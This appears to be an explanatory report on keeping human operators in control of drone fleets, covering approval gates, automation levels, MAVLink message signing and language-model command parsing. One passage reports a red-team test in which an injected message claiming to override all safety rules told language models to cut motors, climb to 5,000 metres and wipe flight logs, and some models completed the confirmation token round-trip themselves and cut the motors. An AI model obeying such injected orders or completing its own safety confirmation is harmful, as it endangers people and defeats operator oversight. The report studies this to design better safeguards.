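# Human control of multi-vehicle robotic systems through a command-and-control interface

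## What does it mean to keep a person in control of many vehicles?

A multi-vehicle robotic system is a group of unmanned aircraft, ground robots or boats that work on a common task under the direction of one person or a small team. Armies use these systems for surveillance and attack, rescue services use them to search for missing people, and others use them to monitor infrastructure. The operator is the person who gives orders and supervises the vehicles through the command-and-control layer, the software that sends out orders and brings back reports. AI components now do some of the work that operators used to do themselves, such as planning a route or spotting a person in a video image. These components use trained models to interpret, plan, recognise or recommend. Being "in control" can therefore mean very different things, depending largely on which of these jobs the person still does.

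For example, one operator in a control room might look after four unarmed camera drones at a port at night. The drones patrol the quays, the container yard and the perimeter fence. They cruise at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour, so a drone that nobody has looked at for a minute has flown another 900 metres.

### The parts of the system

*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) divides a system of this kind into five parts. At the port, the vehicles are four drones, each with a camera, motors and an onboard computer. Radio links connect them to the control room and sometimes to one another. Coordination software divides an objective ("pass every stretch of fence once in ten minutes") among the drones. The command-and-control layer holds the overall plan and the authority to change it, and the operator's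 screen shows the map, the video and the alerts. In the paper, human oversight is part of the command-and-control layer. This section treats the people and the software separately, which is clearer when the question is what passes between them.

A fault in one part of the system can mislead someone who is looking at another part. If a stack of containers blocks the radio link to a drone, the map may keep showing the drone's last known position, and the operator may still believe that the drone would receive an order to turn back.

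AI components can sit at almost any point in this chain. A recognition model on the drone labels shapes in the camera picture, a planner in the coordination software draws the routes, and another model may rank the alerts before they reach the screen. The newest use is to interpret what the operator says or types. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, announced up to $100 million in awards for an orchestrator, which is software that turns one commander's intent into coordinated tasks for a mixed fleet (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), the guidance for bidders includes sample orders such as one to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a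 named line. A person gives that order once, and from then on the software has to judge what counts as a threat. The same guidance requires an accurate display of the state of the radio links, to prevent "false assumptions of control". ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that the programme has since moved forward and that the Pentagon plans to publish the results once the contest ends.

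A component's place in the system affects how much of the operation its mistakes can disrupt. A recognition model that misses a dinghy leaves an error in one camera's view of one stretch of water, while an orchestrator that misreads an order can send all four drones to the wrong quay.

### From several people per drone to several drones per person

Unmanned vehicles have so far needed a lot of people. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* lists a basic crew of two for that large armed drone, a pilot and a second person who operates the sensors and guides the weapons, in addition to maintenance crews. Even the smallest drones can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times in March 2026.

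The ratio of operators to vehicles has begun to reverse. One operator can now control up to three Reapers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. According to The Straits Times, the company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in Ukraine in September 2025, with a single operator controlling one scout drone and two bombers, and says it has since tested groups of up to 25. The largest figure in *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) is 174 ground and air vehicles supervised by one person.

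These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The six people per small drone include those who maintain it, and maintenance is still needed when one operator takes on a second aircraft. The person with 174 vehicles does not do for each of them what a Reaper pilot does for one. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles a person can control effectively at the same time. Finding that number requires experiments, and a demonstration with a large fleet is not enough.

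The job has changed along with the ratio. Engineers call the new job supervisory control. A computer runs the machine for short periods and under limited conditions, while a person watches, gives new instructions from time to time and takes over when something goes wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and the port operator's job fits that description on a quiet night.

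### Central control and swarms

A multi-vehicle system can divide work among its vehicles through central or decentralised control. Under central control, one command computer gathers reports from all the vehicles, plans for the whole group and sends each vehicle its part. When a drone at the port runs low on battery, the control-room computer redraws the other three patrols to cover the gap. Under decentralised control, there is no command computer. Each drone follows a few local rules, such as keeping a certain distance from its neighbours and heading for the stretch that no drone has visited lately, and the patrol pattern emerges from their interactions.

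People use the word "swarm" for both. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich apply it to any three or more unmanned vehicles under one command with a shared objective. Barca reports that many researchers reserve it for robots that have no central control and no view of the whole group. Barca judges one experimental system of nine robots, six of them virtual, to be closer to an ordinary multi-robot system because every robot depended on one control centre. A practical test of a true swarm is whether the group would still act together if only some of its members could reach the centre. The word is worth keeping for vehicles that coordinate among themselves and that a person commands as a group. The port's drones don't qualify, because if they are cut off from the control room, each can at most follow the instructions it already carries.

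A person can steer a true swarm, though less directly. Barca lists four ways to do this. The operator can pick a behaviour from a library, change the settings of the robots' rules, place virtual markers in the environment for the robots to respond to, or steer one robot that the others follow. Changing a setting is the least direct, because the result depends on how the robots then interact.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich come close to saying that a person cannot control a swarm. They rate central control high and decentralised control low for what they call human integration, and they hold that keeping a person actively involved in a decentralised swarm's decisions becomes "virtually impossible". There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The ratings summarise trends in earlier studies and are not measurements. According to the abstract, central control does better on every metric,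 but it is rated lower on fault tolerance and robust communication, even with backup equipment. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also recommend an improved central design that lets individual vehicles make their own decisions within broad limits. This nearly matches their description of a hybrid design, yet they rate hybrids low for human integration.

A system already in use in Ukraine is also evidence against the strong form of the claim. The Straits Times reports that drones running software called Pasika find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike a target that the operator has identified. So although it is virtually impossible for a person to approve every small movement in a self-coordinating group, a person may still be able to approve the few steps that matter most.

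### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described by whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces this vague picture with a causal question: would the system have produced its result without the person? The person is a gate if it would not have, and a switch if it would have but the person could have prevented or changed the result.

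For the port this comes down to asking what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose that a camera picks up a small boat near a tanker berth, and the software works out that drone 3 could get a better view. The action in question is one movement by one drone. (In other systems the unit that a person approves may be a task or an entire mission, and it always pays to ask which.)

- With a human in the loop, the proposal appears on the screen and waits. If the operator has gone to fetch coffee, drone 3 stays on its patrol.
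- With a human on the loop, the proposal appears with a countdown of, say, ten seconds. If the operator has gone to fetch coffee, drone 3 leaves for the berth when the time runs out. A press of a button would have kept it back.
- With the human out of the loop, drone 3 leaves for the berth, and the operator has no means of stopping it, or no time to.

In the last two cases, the outcome is the same if the operator does nothing. The cases differ in whether the operator really could have stepped in, which can depend on a radio link or on where the operator was looking.

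Baum and Laux point out that when a system requires a person's sign-off, that person is in the loop even if sign-off has become so routine that they press "approve" without reading. The phrase "in the loop" describes a position in a chain of causes. Whether the person had the information, time and authority to use that position well is a separate question, and is the subject of theories of meaningful human control. The phrase also doesn't specify how to build a good approval gate, the point in the software where a proposed action waits for a person. Conversely, someone on the loop who watches attentively and lets every action pass has changed nothing, but would have vetoed a faulty action.

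People can also influence a system before or after it operates. The port operator might close the air over the passenger terminal to the drones before the shift, or read the flight logs the next morning and adjust the planner. Baum and Laux count both as ways of being on the loop. But neither lets the operator stop drone 3's current movement, so for vehicles in motion it is safer to reserve the term "on the loop" for a person who can intervene as they move.

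The same machine can fit different labels at different times. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an armed drone from the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission under a supervisor who only has the power to intervene, and Anduril has marketed it that way. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator in the field makes the final decision on each target. The Altius can have a person on the loop or in the loop, depending on how its owner has set it up and on the standing orders. An operator can also do both in a single mission, supervising for an hour and then making a decision directly.

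### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) offers a finer scale than in, on and out of the loop. Written about remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, it ranks the ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer in ten levels. The table lists the levels in the form that later became standard and applies each to the boat at the tanker berth.

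| Level | What the computer does | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator spots the boat and flies drone 3 there by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every way of getting a camera onto the boat |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the two nearest drones |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen suggests drone 3, and the operator enters the order |
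| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Drone 3 goes once the operator presses "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Drone 3 goes after ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Drone 3 goes, and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Drone 3 goes, and the operator finds out by opening the log |
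| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its own rules call for it | Drone 3 goes, and a message appears only if the software scores the boat as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Drone 3 goes, and no command from the operator changes that |

Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the others, although the scale presents each level as handing over only a little more control than the last. From level 6 on, the drone goes ahead even if the operator is absent, whereas up to level 5 nothing happens without the operator. The two levels can look almost alike on a screen because both can appear as a box with a button in it.

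Above level 6, the level number is also a weaker guide than it seems to whether a person can still intervene. A drone that sets off at level 7 may take a minute to reach the berth, which gives the operator time to call it back, but a camera at level 7 takes a photograph too quickly for the operator to stop it.

A single number for a whole system also hides differences between its functions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that they should choose carefully, because automation changes what people do rather than simply relieving them of work. In the boat example, the choice of action may be at level 5, with the operator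 approving every dispatch. But a camera that steers itself has gathered the information and a recognition model has classified the shape as a boat, so the operator judges the proposal on evidence that the software selected. If the operator approves, an autopilot will do the flying.

### Four answers for one port

Baum and Laux apply their test to a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for route choice, and neither in nor on the loop for emergency braking. The tasks at the port can be divided in the same way.

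No drone launches until the operator has approved the flight, so a human is in the loop for launches.

Once a drone is in the air, the planner changes its route whenever wind, battery charge or the position of another drone requires it. The new route appears on the map, and the drone follows it immediately. The operator is on the loop because they can order the drone to hold or send it back, but only if they are looking. If they spend forty seconds watching another drone's video, the first drone can fly 600 metres along a route that nobody has checked.

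The cameras are harder to classify. The recognition model turns each of the four cameras towards whatever it scores as a person or a boat, and the operator can take over any of them by hand. The operator is therefore nominally on the loop for all four, but one person can follow only one picture closely while the software points the other three cameras.

The software raises an alert only when the model's confidence in a detection passes a set threshold. Detections below the threshold never appear on the screen, so the operator cannot overrule the software's decision not to raise an alert. Someone chose the threshold before the shift, and someone may review the recordings afterwards, but no person takes part in that decision while the boat is at the berth.

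The port authority could announce that its drones operate with a human in the loop, but that would be true only of the launches. No human was involved in choosing the route that took a drone over a moored yacht, zooming the camera in on the people on deck, or deciding whether to send an alert.

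## How can the interface make an action wait for a person's order?

At the port, only launches wait for the operator. Suppose the port authority also wants drones to wait for the operator's order or approval before they leave the patrol route to look at a boat. Its supplier then has to build an approval gate into the command-and-control layer. A box on the screen with an "approve" button is easy to program. It is harder to ensure that nothing can bypass the box and that the drone then does what the box described.

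### One order from start to finish

The operator notices a small boat near the tanker berth and types "get a camera on that boat". An AI component, now often a language model, turns the sentence into a structured command, a short record with fixed fields that ordinary software can check. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes a record with four fields: the action, the drone or team assigned to it, details such as the place or the camera, and the model's confidence in its interpretation, from 0 to 1. Only 13 actions are possible, including INSPECT, SURVEY and ABORT, and an unclear order becomes UNKNOWN. The software also rejects any action the drone cannot perform in its current state, such as landing when it is already on the ground.

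The operator gave no height, so the software has to ask for one or assume one. *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that run laboratory instruments, allows for both. An incomplete request comes back with questions, and any value the software filled in appears next to the proposal as an assumption. On the port's screen this might read "height not given, 60 metres assumed". Like drones, laboratory instruments can hurt people and have no undo command, so they are a closer parallel than most office software.

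*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that sits between a language model and a drone and treats the model as an untrusted source of commands. Using fixed rules and no AI, the server checks who sent the command, what state the drone is in, how dangerous the command is, and whether this sender may give it. It also checks the height, speed and destination against set limits and a geofence, a boundary on the map that the drone may not cross. The server blocks any command that fails a check, and the command also stays blocked if the checking code itself breaks down. The whole series of checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, too short a delay to justify leaving any out.

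Fixed rules can go wrong too. Some drone software measures height from sea level, some measures it from the take-off point, and some uses values that increase downwards. In the code that Ramos Silva and Burke wrote, confusion between these scales five times turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground.

A plan can also pass every check and still be wrong. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) reports three plans that sent an extra robot to a pickup that already had a carrier, even though both assignments were valid in form. Whenever a check changes a robot's assignment or destination, the researchers compare what the software sends to the fleet with the operator's original command.

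A preview on the map lets the operator make the same comparison. It should show the typed sentence beside the plan, every drone that would move, each one's route and height, and the stretch of fence that drone 3 would leave uncovered. Any check that alters the plan has to run before the preview appears, so that the drones fly the plan the operator approved.

The operator presses "approve", and the command-and-control layer sends the order. Suppose the port's drones use MAVLink, the common language of open-source autopilots, which run on millions of vehicles according to Ramos Silva and Burke. A MAVLink order is a command number with up to seven values, such as a position and a height. The drone replies with an acknowledgement. MAVLink's *Command Protocol* defines "accepted" to mean that the command is valid and the drone will attempt it. Some long-running commands also bring progress reports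 and a final result, but most bring only "accepted", so the control software has to determine from drone 3's position whether it has reached the berth.

If no acknowledgement arrives, the control station resends the command up to a set number of times. If there is still no reply, nobody in the control room knows whether the order was lost or only the acknowledgement. The screen should show "sent, not confirmed" rather than "failed", because the drone may already be on its way. The software logs each step as it happens, including those that produce no result.

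### The gate as a state machine

A programmer would write the gate as a state machine. A proposed action is always in exactly one of a few states, and only listed events can move it to another. The table shows these states and events for drone 3's trip to the berth.

| State | What has happened | What can come next | What the operator's silence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The plan has passed the checks but is not yet on the screen | Shown or expired | Drone 3 stays on patrol |
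| Shown | The operator can see the plan and both buttons | Approved, refused or expired | Drone 3 stays on patrol, and the proposal expires at its deadline |
| Refused | The operator has said no | Nothing | Drone 3 stays on patrol |
| Expired | The deadline has passed and no order has gone out | Nothing | Drone 3 stays on patrol |
| Approved | The operator has said yes, but the order has not gone out | Dispatched or expired, or refused if the operator withdraws in time | Drone 3 goes as soon as the order reaches it |
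| Dispatched | The order has gone out | Nothing, since the gate has done its work | Drone 3 carries on until it has finished |

Drone 3 does not act until the operator approves. Once the order has gone out, the drone carries it out unless a new order to stop reaches it in time.

A late click cannot approve a proposal that was refused or has expired. If the boat is still there, the software has to propose the trip again. Drone 3 stays on patrol in both cases, but they are still worth distinguishing, because an operator who refused has decided against the plan, while one who let it expire may never have seen it.

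An approved order normally waits a fraction of a second, but it can wait minutes if a stack of containers blocks the radio link. Without a deadline, drone 3 would receive the order whenever the link came back and set off for a boat that had already left.

### Consent, exception and unprompted orders

The gate in the table keeps the operator in the loop, which is also called management by consent. The version with a countdown and a veto is management by exception. A programmer can convert the first into the second just by making a proposal in the "shown" state become approved instead of expired when its deadline passes. Since this change hardly shows on the screen, a port that buys such a system should ask for the table of states as well as a picture of the screen.

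The countdown should start only when the operator can see the proposed plan. If it starts when the software makes the proposal, and three proposals come at once, the operator may have ten seconds for the one at the top of the screen and almost none for the one at the bottom. If the screen has lost its connection, the countdown should not start, because no one could press the button.

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to factory management. They quote Frederick Taylor's advice of 1911 that an assistant should go over the reports and point out the exceptions before the manager sees them. Computers later took over this filtering. Dekker and Woods argue that the supervisor has too little evidence to justify stepping in early on, and that later the trouble has grown and time is short. Drone 3's trip has the same problem on a small scale.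 The operator may have no good reason for a veto during the countdown, and may see one only in the video, once the drone is over the boat.

If the operator faints or the screen freezes, a port that works by consent doesn't send an aircraft to inspect a boat, while a port that works by exception sends it without anyone having considered the flight. When the trip is towards people or property, missing the flight usually does less harm than making it unreviewed.

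When a drone's battery is running out, waiting for an order is more dangerous than acting without one. If drone 2 needs the operator's consent to come home and the operator doesn't answer, it stays in the air until it falls. Ramos Silva and Burke's server therefore sends a drone home automatically when the battery drops to 25 per cent, and lands it at 10 per cent. It also accepts emergency orders to land or return without confirmation. When the server has lost track of a drone's state, it still allows commands that bring the drone to rest, such as "hold" and "land", but refuses commands that start new movement. This is a sensible default, though landing is not safe everywhere, and above a tanker berth the port might prefer "hold".

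A person can also start every action without a prompt from the system. In *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, Krishnan and Ting (2026) propose a successor to their 2014 Android app, which borrowed its controls from strategy games like StarCraft II, where the player selects some units and then tells them what to do. By giving the order, the operator authorises the action. A confirmation step still helps, since the operator may have selected the wrong drone or the AI component may have misread the operator's sentence.

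Under consent, the software chooses which action to propose and when, and the operator can only approve or reject it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, found that airline pilots often missed conflicts in the actions that their automation proposed. An operator who works without prompts has to think an action through before ordering it, but gets no help noticing the boat. If the operator looks away, drone 3 stays on patrol and nothing on the screen shows that there was a decision to make.

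### Closing the ways round the gate

A gate is merely advisory if the AI component can command a drone without passing through it. A simple test for a gate that works by consent is to disconnect the approval screen and let the AI component propose a trip for drone 3. If the drone moves, the gate is advisory.

The surest way to make an action wait for a person's order is to give the AI component no authority over the vehicles. It can write proposals, but only a separate program can send orders. *AgentCap* (2026) describes this kind of arrangement for AI agents that use software tools. The agent must request permission for each tool call. If the request passes every check, the agent receives a signed, short-lived token, which a gateway verifies before forwarding the call. In *AgentCap*, a written policy grants the permission. A version adapted to keep a person in the loop would also have to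 require the operator's approval before issuing the token.

Ramos Silva and Burke's experiments show that a confirmation step does not ensure a person's approval if the AI component can complete the step itself. Their server answers a dangerous command with a one-time token and a plain description of the consequences, and it acts only if the sender repeats the command with the token. They tested this with a message that claimed to override all safety rules and ordered the model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and wipe the flight logs. The server rejected every forged authorisation code, and the altitude limit stopped the climb every time. But some models kept trying, received a genuine token, sent it back as instructed and cut the motors of the simulated drone. A model with 4 billion parameters and one with 235 billion both did this.

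The model had received the token in the same reply as the warning, so it could complete the confirmation without any person knowing. Ramos Silva and Burke call their gate "a round-trip, not a wall" and leave a second step over a separate channel for future work. At the port, approval would have to come from a console or hardware key that the AI component can neither read nor operate.

Their server required a token for the command to kill the motors, but one mode of the emergency stop also killed the motors and didn't require a token. They have since fixed this. A gate has to cover every command that can produce the same physical effect, whatever the command is called.

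### What an approval covers, and when it lapses

The word "approved" is dangerous on its own because it doesn't specify what the operator approved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a grant of authority name the resource, the permitted operation, the limits on its values, the expiry time, whether the holder may pass it on, and any approval it still requires. For the boat, a grant could read "drone 3, inspect, berth 4, no lower than 60 metres, until 02:20, not transferable".

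*LAP* ties an approval to its content with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the data and that changes if any value changes. The human approver signs a token that contains the fingerprint of the exact task settings, the device and the operation. If the planner changes a setting after the approval, for example to 30 metres for a better picture, the fingerprint no longer matches and the device refuses. Each token also carries a serial number that the device records, so one approval allows one execution. These checks prevent an AI component from getting approval for a gentle action and using it for a rougher one.

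A fingerprint of the order does not protect against changes in the world. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approved invoice whose supplier is blocked before the payment goes out, so that the order to pay is unchanged but no longer makes sense. The paper's method therefore ties the approval to the circumstances as well as the order, and a relevant change cancels it. At the port, if the harbour master closes the air over berth 4 thirty seconds after the operator approves drone 3's trip, the software should drop the approval and ask again.

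Someone has to choose which changes cancel an approval. A drone's battery level and position change every second, so if every change counted, no drone would ever leave. If too few changes count, a drone could leave on an approval whose reasons no longer hold. For drone 3, a reasonable list might include the boat's position to within 50 metres, the closed areas on the map, and whether the battery still has enough charge for the round trip.

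One-use approvals must also work with MAVLink's repeated sending. If the first acknowledgement is lost and the control station sends the order again, drone 3 must not treat the repeat as an order for a second trip. *Beyond Approved Actions* marks the approval as used just before the action starts, so a retry cannot use it again. For a drone, this means the software may repeat the same message but may not use the old approval for a new order.

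### Checks on board the drone

All of this can run on the control-room computer, which is the natural place for it under central control. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich point out that operators of a centrally controlled group deal mainly with the central entity and not with each vehicle, so one gate can cover the whole fleet. But if a drone obeys every order it receives by radio, another program or a stranger's laptop can still command it directly, so the drone itself has to refuse orders that did not pass through the gate.

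MAVLink has one setting that makes the vehicle itself wait for approval. Described in MAVLink's *Arm Authorization*, it makes the drone request approval from an outside authoriser before arming its motors (making them ready to spin). The authoriser can check the drone's data and other information, such as the weather, and then accepts the request, rejects it temporarily or denies it. An acceptance is valid for a specified number of seconds. A refusal can include a reason, such as airspace in use, and MAVSDK's *arm authorizer server*, part of a programming library for MAVLink, lists a timeout among the reasons. If the authoriser needs a long time to decide, MAVLink's documentation recommends a different procedure so that the drone does not arm unexpectedly.

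This comes close to the port's gate for launches but falls short in two ways. The authoriser can be a program rather than a person, since the feature exists to meet the rules of NASA's traffic management system for drones. The feature also controls only the arming of the motors, so once drone 3 is flying, it can leave for the berth without further authorisation.

A person's approval should also never switch off the system's hard limits. In Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues' *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations work, learned models propose actions and a person approves the consequential ones, but a rules engine can still block an action that breaks a hard limit. If a tired operator approves a flight for drone 3 at 5 metres over a crane, the drone should still not fly it.

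### What a signature on a command proves

MAVLink also lets a drone check where its orders come from. The sender and the drone both hold the same secret key of 32 bytes. For each message, the sender's software joins the key, the message, a number for the radio link and a timestamp, and calculates a fingerprint with a standard method called SHA-256. The first 48 bits of the result are the signature:

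signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + timestamp)

The drone does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the drone should discard a message if the signatures differ, or if the timestamp is older than the previous message's in the same stream or more than a minute behind the drone's clock. There are about 281 trillion possible signatures, so someone without the key is very unlikely to guess the right one.

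A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the key sent the message, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it is not a recording of an earlier message. It doesn't show which holder sent it, because everyone with the key can produce the same signature. It also doesn't show whether a person considered the order, because the software signs automatically. PX4, one of the two main open-source autopilots, signs every outgoing message once signing is on. An order that the operator studied for a minute, one that went out when a countdown ended, and one that a faulty planner sent at random would all carry equally valid signatures.

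Many drones may not check even this much. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* states that signing is off by default, and a drone with signing off accepts any message. With signing on, it rejects unsigned messages except for a few kinds, such as collision warnings. Signing does not encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read the orders. Separately, MAVLink lets a control station request command of a vehicle, and the reply can be ["Already under control"]. This exchange establishes which station is in charge, but not whether a person there has approved an action.

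The port could keep the signing key in the gate alone and have the gate sign an order to leave the patrol route only after an approval. Drone 3 could then treat the signature as evidence of approval, though this would depend entirely on the gate's code. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a more direct solution for AI agents. Each signed message has one flag for "the agent is acting within its mandate" and another for "a human approved this specific action". The second flag requires the approver's own signature over a fingerprint of the message. A drone that could read this format could fly its patrol on the mandate alone but require the human signature for a trip to the berth. The signature would still prove only that someone used the operator's key to approve the action. Cryptography cannot show whether that person looked at the map first.

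### Every waypoint, every task or the whole mission

The rule "a person approves each action" can give that person very different amounts of control, depending on what counts as one action. Suppose the berth is 900 metres from drone 3's patrol route and the planner places a waypoint, a point the drone flies to before heading for the next, every 150 metres.

| What the operator approves | An example | What the software still decides |
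|---|---|---|
| Every waypoint | "Drone 3 to the next point, 150 metres east, at 60 metres" | How to fly there, where to point the camera, and which waypoint to propose next |
| Every task | "Drone 3 to inspect the boat at berth 4 for five minutes, no lower than 60 metres, then return" | The route, the speed, the viewing angle, and what to do if the boat moves |
| The whole mission | "All drones to patrol until 06:00 and inspect any boat within 50 metres of a tanker" | What counts as a boat, which drone goes, when and how often, and which stretch of fence to leave |

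If the operator approves every waypoint, drone 3's trip takes six approvals in a minute, and four drones in steady flight would need 24 a minute. Besides taking up the operator's time, approving points one by one can hide a dangerous route. Each of the six points may look harmless while the line through them passes over a moored yacht. *LAP* describes the same problem in laboratories, where each step of a sequence can be safe but the combination dangerous, and it has a coordinator that can see the whole workflow check the combinations.

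Some movements are too quick for any kind of approval. In *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (Agarwal, Alonso-Mora and Sun, 2025), three small drones carried a 1.4-kilogram load on cables, and each drone replanned its own path ten times a second. A person could not approve 30 plans a second, but could approve the load's path, which the drones received in advance. Drone 3's swerve to avoid a crane is also too quick for a person to approve.

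An operator who approves a whole mission at once has little to do during the night, but also little say in what happens. If they approve the mission at ten in the evening and the boat turns up at two, they have no decision left to make. This matters less when the order describes the mission precisely. In one mode of Ramos Silva and Burke's server, the autopilot receives a fixed list of waypoints that no model can revise during the flight, so an operator who approves the list has seen every turn in advance. The sample order for the Pentagon's orchestrator is just as quick to approve, but it leaves "threat" undefined and specifies far less of the mission in advance.

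Requiring approval for each task seems to suit the boat case best, because at that level the operator can judge whether the boat deserves a look and whether drone 3 can be spared. The approval also needs limits of place and time, because "inspect the boat" could take drone 3 out to sea if the boat leaves the harbour. In the four-drone tests in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), every order expired after six steps, and the drone then held its position until a new order came. The commander in those tests was an AI model. The rule would work for a person too, although a slow commander of either kind brings the whole fleet to a stop.

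The port can use different units for different operations. *LAP* sorts operations by hazard. Routine and reversible operations need no approval. Operations that are costly or hard to reverse need either a fresh approval or a standing grant, which is a permission given in advance for a limited class of actions. Hazardous operations always need a human signature. *LAP* recommends standing grants for frequent costly operations, so that prompts stay rare enough for people to read them. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich divide search and rescue in a similar way. The operator mostly supervises the swarm but may have to personally pinpoint the victim in the camera picture.

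At the port, small changes to the patrol could go ahead without approval, trips to the berths could fall under a grant that expires at dawn, and every flight over the passenger terminal could require separate approval. The grant is in effect a mission order, so the port should examine it just as carefully. The port should also check how actions are assigned to these categories. *LAP* warns that a laboratory may label a hazardous operation as routine, through carelessness or to avoid having to ask. The approval gate would then let the operation through even though it was working correctly.

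### Two people for one action

For the most hazardous operations, *LAP* recommends that two people give their approval. This addresses the risk that an approver may sign without reading, which no signature can prevent. The second approval adds one state to the state machine, between "shown" and "approved". After one person approves, the proposal waits in that state for the other, and drone 3 stays where it is. The proposal ends if either person refuses or the deadline passes.

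When an action needs approval from two people, each needs a separate key, and the software has to check that the keys belong to different people. A second button on the same screen is not enough, because one person can press both. Both approvers must sign the same fingerprint, so that the shift leader doesn't approve a flight at 60 metres while the harbour master approves one at 30. It also helps to hide each answer until both have responded. Someone who sees that a colleague has already approved has a reason not to look closely, so two approvals may bring no more scrutiny than one.

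The rule also makes an action more likely to fail because someone doesn't answer. If the harbour master is asleep, no drone can fly over the passenger terminal, even if there is a fire there. The port could reserve the rule for actions that can wait, or name a third person who may step in. Under management by exception, by contrast, either person can veto an action, so a second person adds another chance to stop it without adding delay. But each may also rely on the other to keep watch.

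### What the log must hold

Suppose that drone 3 hits a crane on its way to the berth, and an investigator arrives in the morning. The flight data will show where the drone went. It will not show who wanted it to go there. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control the actions of AI agents, lists what a record of each action must contain:

- the action with its exact values and time
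- the context at the time of the decision
- the person on whose behalf the agent acted, and the identity of the agent itself
- the decision, the rule behind it and the reason
- the approver, their answer and its time, if the action needed approval
- the result, including any errors
- a signature that others can verify later without access to the system

The specification requires such records for denied and postponed actions as well as for those that went ahead.

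To help an investigator review a human approval, the log should also keep the preview as the operator saw it, with the original sentence, the route on the map and any assumed values. It should record how long the preview was on the screen before the click, because otherwise an approval after half a second looks the same as one after forty seconds. Some gates let an action go ahead unless the operator objects before a countdown ends. In that case, the log has to distinguish a deliberate approval from an expired countdown, and should never name the operator as approver when the time simply ran out.

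An AI component's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. Grosvenor and colleagues have reviewers audit the sequence of commands, rule decisions and confirmations rather than a language model's account of what it did. After the crash, a model can write a plausible reason for the flight even if that reason played no part in the decision.

The port can't rely on MAVLink's signatures here either. MAVLink's documentation advises developers to strip them from messages before storing telemetry logs, so that an attacker can't collect them and try to work out the key. The gate's log therefore needs its own signature, which the log of Ramos Silva and Burke's server still lacks. That server does record everything, including refusals. The port should also record expired proposals, because the next investigation may be about a theft from the tanker berth on a night when drone 3 never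 left its patrol. The investigator will want to know whether the software proposed a look at the boat, when the proposal appeared on the screen, and when it expired.

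## What changes when orders are given in plain language to an AI model?

At the port, the operator speaks or types a sentence, and a language model turns it into the structured command that the approval gate holds. The operator no longer has to find drone 3 in a menu, choose "inspect" and mark a point on the map. But with menus, the operator has to specify details that a sentence can leave out. The model has to fill in those missing details, and it can get them wrong.

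### From a sentence to a command

Suppose the operator says, "Drone three, have a look at that boat and stay with it until six." A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and the language model parses it into a drone, two actions, an object and an end time. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, a compound order like this becomes a list of simple commands, such as GOTO followed by INSPECT.

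To interpret an order that mentions "that boat", the software needs a list of things the operator could mean, such as objects on the map, shapes the recognition model has marked in the video, and whatever the operator last clicked. Krishnan and Ting propose a separate AI layer for this step. A detector on the drone looks for the described object and draws a box around it on a paused picture, and the operator taps to accept it. If the order is to follow the red sedan and the camera shows two, the detector draws a box around each and the operator taps the right one.

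The model also has to choose actions that the drones can perform. Krishnan and Ting use constrained decoding, which blocks any next piece of text that would break the command format. This prevents malformed commands, but the model can still produce a well-formed command to fly to the wrong place. Each command therefore has to pass fixed checks, and any failure goes back to the operator as a question. The output is always a list of commands, a question, or a refusal with a reason.

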